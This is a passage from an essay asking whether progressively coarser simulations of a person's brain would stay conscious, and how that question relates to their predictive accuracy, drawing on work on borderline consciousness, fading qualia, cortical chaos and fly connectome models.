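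These results also show no sudden jump in accuracy. On the 150 survey questions, accuracy rose by only two to four points at each step, from the model given a fifth of the interview to the model with further training. A sudden change in consciousness could still have gone unnoticed, because nobody measured consciousness.

Researchers could attribute a plateau to consciousness only if a conscious predictor kept improving with the same information. They could give the interview transcripts to people who have never met the participants and pay them for correct predictions. If these readers did much better than any program on the questions about inner life, but only equally well on the rest, that would be some evidence that having experiences helps predict them. A better program might still match the readers within a year.

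## A brain simulation made coarser one step at a time

There could be simulations with every amount of detail between an exact simulation of the friend from the café and a language model's sketch of them. Suppose an engineer builds a million simulations of the friend and lines them up, each very slightly less detailed than the one before. The first tracks individual molecules. Further along, each synapse, the junction between two neurons, is a single number. Later, one unit stands for a thousand neighbouring neurons, then for a whole region of the brain. Near the end, only a few dozen quantities remain, such as hunger and mood, and the last simulation is just the stereotype "regular customer, orders soup".

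If the molecular simulation is conscious and the stereotype isn't, then either a conscious simulation is next to a non-conscious one somewhere in the line, so that merging two units ends the friend's experience, or some of the simulations are borderline, neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. Anyone who thinks no digital simulation is conscious will reject the assumption that the molecular one is.

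### Faint is not the same as borderline

Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that consciousness has borderline cases, as baldness does. A man who has lost some of his hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs won't settle the question.

A faint experience is different from a borderline case of consciousness. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares faint experience to a dim lamp, which is definitely on. He argues that experience can be more or less intense, or closer to dreaming, but denies that there are borderline cases, in which a being is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious.

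If Simon is right, the friend's experience could still grow fainter as the simulations got coarser, before ending abruptly. The last conscious simulation might have hardly any experience, in which case a builder who made it would have created much less than a person.

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in 2016 that states of consciousness differ along several dimensions, so a single number may not describe how conscious a simulation is. A coarse simulation of the friend might lose the vividness of colours but keep a clear sense of time passing.

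### Why some philosophers think there is a sharp edge

The philosopher Michael Antony argues in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) that the concept of a conscious state doesn't meet the conditions for conceiving of borderline cases. To grasp that "bald" is vague, we have to be able to picture a row of men with less and less hair. As Schwitzgebel explains, Antony thinks there is no property we can picture decreasing in the same way for consciousness. It can't be having a point of view, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. It can't be having a certain number of neurons either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness is neutral about whether consciousness is physical.

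Simon argues similarly that consciousness has no borderline cases, but he uses a different test. In a room of European men of ordinary size, a man who is 5 feet 10 is a borderline case of "tall", and anyone who understands the word can see why from his height. Simon thinks every borderline case must have a description that shows competent speakers what makes it borderline. He argues that no description of neurons, functions or behaviour could do this for consciousness, because one can conceive of a zombie that fits any such description, and a zombie is definitely not conscious.

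He specifically rules out examples drawn from a series of systems with less and less functional complexity, which is what the engineer has built. He would say that someone could know everything about how simulation number 612,000 works and still have no reason to call it borderline rather than conscious or not conscious.

Schwitzgebel replies that these arguments show at most that our concepts are limited. People who try to imagine a borderline state ask what it would be like to be in it, but being in it isn't definitely like anything. He compares them to a pupil who rejects imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3i sheep. In 1500, people poorly understood what gold was and what it was to be alive, but their words still referred to real things. This seems a good reply, because the engineer's question is about the simulations, and what we can imagine is weak evidence about them.

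Michael Tye thinks that borderline consciousness makes no sense, but also that any physical basis for consciousness must have borderline cases, according to *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of his 2021 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. To reconcile these views, he proposes that the smallest constituents of matter already have a basic, contentless form of consciousness, which he calls consciousness*. A larger system acquires it when its parts form representations that are ready to guide action and thought. The reviewer objects that Tye still needs an arbitrary cutoff because, as Tye admits, it can be vague whether parts form such representations. A simulated memory that only sometimes affected what the simulated friend did next would be a vague case.

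The reviewer would prefer to give up the idea that consciousness has a sharp boundary. In the nineteenth century, many people would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought living things contained a vital force. Biologists now describe viruses as borderline alive. We may similarly feel that consciousness must be on or off because we think of it as something extra and non-physical.

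Defenders of an abrupt limit on prediction need functionalism, or something like it, to argue that an accurate simulation is conscious, but they also need consciousness to have a sharp boundary. According to *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (Antony 2006), if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of functionalism are false. A functionalist who wanted an abrupt limit would have to find a function that a system has either completely or not at all.

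### Why a gradual loss of detail suggests borderline cases

Schwitzgebel's main argument is that most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information, how flexibly an animal learns or how well it represents itself. The engineer reduces all of these a little at a time. None of these theories gives a reason to think that one exact amount is enough and slightly less is not.

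Gradual changes can have sudden effects. Water changes little as it cools until it freezes, when many of its properties change together. Even freezing takes time if one looks closely enough, but Schwitzgebel finds no such general change where consciousness begins or ends. People report dreams from both main kinds of sleep, and anaesthesia has a variety of intermediate states.

Schwitzgebel objects to the view that consciousness could vanish at one step while memory, attention and speech barely change, because consciousness would then make almost no difference to what anyone does. A simulation's predictive accuracy depends on what the simulated friend does, so if behaviour barely changed at that step, accuracy would barely change either.

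Perhaps only a flicker of experience is lost at the point where consciousness disappears. Schwitzgebel compares this flicker to a luminous penny, because having one cent is very different in principle from having no money, though it buys almost nothing. But it is hard to say which simulation would have so little experience. A simulated friend who can recognise the waiter and remember last Tuesday has complicated powers of sight and memory. If that friend is conscious at all, we would expect the experience to be fairly rich. A system simple enough to have the least possible experience would be more like a thermostat, and few people think thermostats are conscious.

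If you accept a theory of this kind, borderline simulations seem more likely than a sharp cutoff. They aren't certain, because some philosophers think even "bald" has an exact cutoff that nobody can discover. If they are right, there would be a last conscious simulation, but its position in the series would matter no more than the hair that separates bald from not bald.

### Ignition

Global workspace theory may seem to identify a step at which consciousness would stop abruptly. According to the theory, a perception or thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. People usually aren't conscious of seeing a picture that appears for 30 milliseconds before a pattern covers it, but most are if it appears for 200 milliseconds. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others have found that the brain's response to such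 pictures often changes suddenly. Activity either dies away or spreads widely and sustains itself. Researchers call this self-sustaining spread ignition.

These experiments change the picture shown to a brain that already has a workspace, so they show how one content becomes conscious in that brain. The engineer changes the workspace itself, which may stop being a workspace gradually even if each content becomes conscious all at once. Similarly, a mousetrap either snaps shut or doesn't, but in a row of traps with weaker and weaker springs, there may be no clear point at which they stop being mousetraps.

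Ignition may not be all-or-none even within one system. Schwitzgebel notes that people's responses and brain activity sometimes fall between the typical conscious and unconscious patterns. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* he adds that an AI system could make information available to only some of its processes, allowing "half-ignitions". Suppose the taste of the soup reaches 100 processes in the friend's brain, 60 in one simulation and 15 in a coarser one. The theory doesn't specify how many processes the taste must reach to be conscious.

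A sudden switch is also easy to build, since even the single unit that keeps a light on after a doorbell rings is all-or-none. The simulations could therefore keep igniting long after they had lost everything else that might make them conscious.

### Chalmers's fading qualia

Chalmers published an argument about a gradual series in the 1990s. Suppose a surgeon replaces the friend's neurons one by one with chips that each respond to every signal exactly as the original neuron did. The friend talks and behaves as before. If the friend had no experiences once every neuron was replaced, their experience must have either vanished with one particular chip or faded along the way.

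Chalmers finds it implausible that a single chip could end the friend's experience. If the experience faded gradually instead, the friend would at some stage look at tomato soup, see only the palest pink, and sincerely insist that it was bright red. They would be completely wrong about their own experience, even though their reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that the friend would be as conscious with a brain made of chips as before.

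His argument depends on behaviour staying the same, which it doesn't in the engineer's simulations. A coarse simulation might call the soup "reddish, I suppose", or give the same stock answer to every question about colour. If experience fades as the simulations get coarser, reports of it may fade too, so there doesn't have to be a stage at which someone is sincerely and systematically wrong about their own experience.

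The argument does apply to some of the early steps. The engineer might replace a long molecular calculation with a formula that makes each simulated neuron respond exactly as it did before. This step leaves the predictions unchanged and, if Chalmers is right, also preserves consciousness. Once merging units changes what the simulated friend does, his argument no longer applies.

### How far one extra spike spreads

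Each step towards a coarser simulation introduces small errors, which can spread quickly through a brain. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) reports that in the cortex of living rats, one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. Overlapping connections and inhibition soon stop the extra spikes from multiplying at this rate, which would otherwise produce over 600,000 in the fourth round alone. Even so, London and colleagues calculate that the amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that this variation carries no information.

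An experiment on awake mice also found a large effect. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to trigger a few extra spikes in a single neuron while they watched 100 to 300 of its neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours were firing more and fewer than 1% were firing less. Earlier researchers had estimated that a spike influences fewer than 1% of nearby neurons. The disturbance was brief, but while it lasted, a computer program could usually identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others.

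In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved its complete state and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that determine events such as whether a synapse passes on a signal. Within 20 milliseconds, the two runs differed more than half as much as two unrelated runs would. With the randomness switched off, a single extra spike still made the whole network's activity diverge, as did a current so weak that it shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds.

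Even the most detailed simulation of the friend would therefore soon produce the wrong spikes. Better measurements would help very little. If errors grew tenfold every 50 milliseconds, for example, measuring the brain a thousand times more precisely would keep the simulation accurate for only another 150 milliseconds.

These errors are no reason to think the simulation isn't conscious. Chance partly determines whether a real synapse passes on a signal, so the friend's own brain could have behaved differently a moment ago, and the friend would still have been conscious.

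The errors don't have to ruin predictions of behaviour either. London and colleagues think the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, not on the exact timing of each spike. Nolte and colleagues found that, despite the chaos, simulated neurons responded reliably to within milliseconds when signals arrived from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses. Two simulations of the friend might differ in nearly every spike while the friend daydreams, yet still give the same answer when the waiter asks for their order.

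### Running a fly's brain from its wiring

Modern supercomputers can simulate entire small nervous systems and simplified mammal-scale brains, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they model connections well, but that researchers have done little to check them against behaviour. It names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

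Some of the best tests come from fruit flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons using a map of the synapses in a fly's brain. Each simulated neuron is little more than a voltage that rises or falls when connected neurons fire, leaks away over time, and produces a spike if it reaches a threshold. The model leaves out neurons' branching shapes, spontaneous activity, and the slower chemical signals that change how neurons respond. Shiu and colleagues chose only one number themselves, the strength of a single synapse, and took the rest from earlier research.

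The researchers then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The model picked 11. When the researchers activated each type in living flies, 10 of those 11 worked, and so did 4 of the 95 that the model had ruled out. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. Because only 14 types worked, always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time, so the model's overall accuracy is less impressive than its finding 10 of the 14.

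Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, added the nerve cord, which controls the legs, for a total of 172,433 neurons. They kept the settings of the earlier model and tested 15 pathways whose effects in real flies are known, of which seven passed. They also put the network in control of a simulated body, where it reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. It reached 18% when they shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, and 2% when they replayed its leg movements with the senses switched off.

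The 95% is a success rate for finding odours, not for predicting what a real fly would do. A real fly might take another route or lose interest. Driving the legs harder on one side turned the simulated fly away from that side, while the neurons that do this in a real fly turn it towards that side. Success is even weaker evidence of a match if the network was trained. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that uses the fly's wiring as its architecture and learns to move a body. If it walks well, the wiring can support walking, but real flies may use the same wiring differently.

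In one of the failures Minnick and colleagues report, a small omission removed a whole behaviour. When something looms over a fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump. The model's giant fibre fired correctly but couldn't activate the neuron that drives the jump, because in real flies the two also have an electrical connection, which the wiring map leaves out. When the researchers added a substitute for that connection, the signal got through. The model's accuracy on escape jumps therefore depended on that one connection, while other pathways worked without it. Even if flies are conscious, it would be odd if their consciousness depended on it too.

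### A digital twin without synapses

A model can also predict what neurons do without simulating how they work. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice watching videos. They could then adapt it to a new mouse with much less data, producing a digital twin of that mouse's visual cortex. For one mouse, whose wiring other researchers also mapped, the typical correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for noise, was 0.58 to 0.76, where 1 would be perfect.

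The twin also predicted responses to moving dots and other patterns that weren't in its training data. But its internal parts don't correspond one-to-one to the mouse's neurons and synapses. It also predicts brain activity rather than actions, and it needs data on how the mouse is running and where its eyes are pointing as input.

| Model | Level of detail | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
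| Rat cortex, Nolte and colleagues | Branching neurons and random synapses | Voltages and spikes | Two runs from one state are more than half diverged within 20 milliseconds |
| Fly brain, Shiu and colleagues | One voltage per neuron, mapped synapses | Which neurons extend the proboscis | 101 of 106 types correct |
| Fly brain and nerve cord, Minnick and colleagues | The same, with a simulated body | Whether known pathways work | 7 of 15 pass |
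| Mouse visual cortex, Wang and colleagues | No simulated synapses | Neurons' responses to videos | Correlation of 0.58 to 0.76 |

These results show that more detail doesn't guarantee better predictions. The rat simulation is the most detailed of the four, yet it can't predict which spikes will occur in a tenth of a second, while the much simpler fly model correctly predicts how most types of neuron affect the proboscis. Because the results come from different animals and tests, they don't show how accuracy falls as one model becomes coarser.

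### Two curves

A graph could show the million simulations of the friend along the bottom, from molecules on the left to the stereotype on the right, with one curve for how accurate each simulation is and another for how conscious it is. Both curves are higher on the left than on the right, but they may fall at different points in between.

But the accuracy curve has a different shape for each kind of action. The curve for the exact spikes in the friend's brain one second from now is close to the bottom even at the left edge. The curve for lunch orders is nearly flat, since the stereotype correctly predicts soup nine times out of ten. The curve for the friend's answer to "What is it like to be you?" probably falls somewhere in the middle, but nobody has measured where. The consciousness curve stays the same whichever action the engineer wants to predict.

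A simulation on the left of the graph can be conscious and still make bad long-range predictions, as Neal suspects would happen with some people's choices. Suppose a simulated friend has a 99.9% chance each second of continuing to match the real one, and never matches again after diverging. After an hour, the chance that the two still match is less than 3%. If they don't, the simulated friend has still been conscious the whole time, but its hour has gone differently from the real friend's. On the right, a model with nothing conscious in it can predict habits almost as well as anything could.

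Suppose consciousness does have a sharp boundary, and simulation 600,000 is conscious but simulation 600,001 is not. The two differ by one merged pair of units, so they will usually make almost the same predictions. Both might be right about 90% of lunch orders, 70% of difficult choices between two options and 5% of the friend's next sentences. None of these figures is a better marker of the boundary than the others, and all of them could be different for another person.

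The engineer could also adjust the numbers in simulation 600,001 to fit the friend's past choices, much as Wang and colleagues fitted their model to each new mouse. The simulation might then predict better than the conscious simulation just before it, without regaining the detail it had lost.

The engineer's line contains only one family of designs, and a non-conscious predictor that isn't a brain simulation might predict more accurately than simulation 600,001. So even if consciousness ended abruptly at one point in the line, that wouldn't show that non-conscious prediction has an abrupt limit at 70% accuracy, or at any other level.

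If some of the simulations are borderline instead, it isn't definitely true or false that the engineer has created someone by running one of them. Whether a simulation coarser than these would be accurate enough depends on the actions to be predicted. An engineer who needs to be right 85% of the time could use the stereotype to predict the friend's lunch orders, but might need a conscious simulation to predict what the friend will say in an argument.
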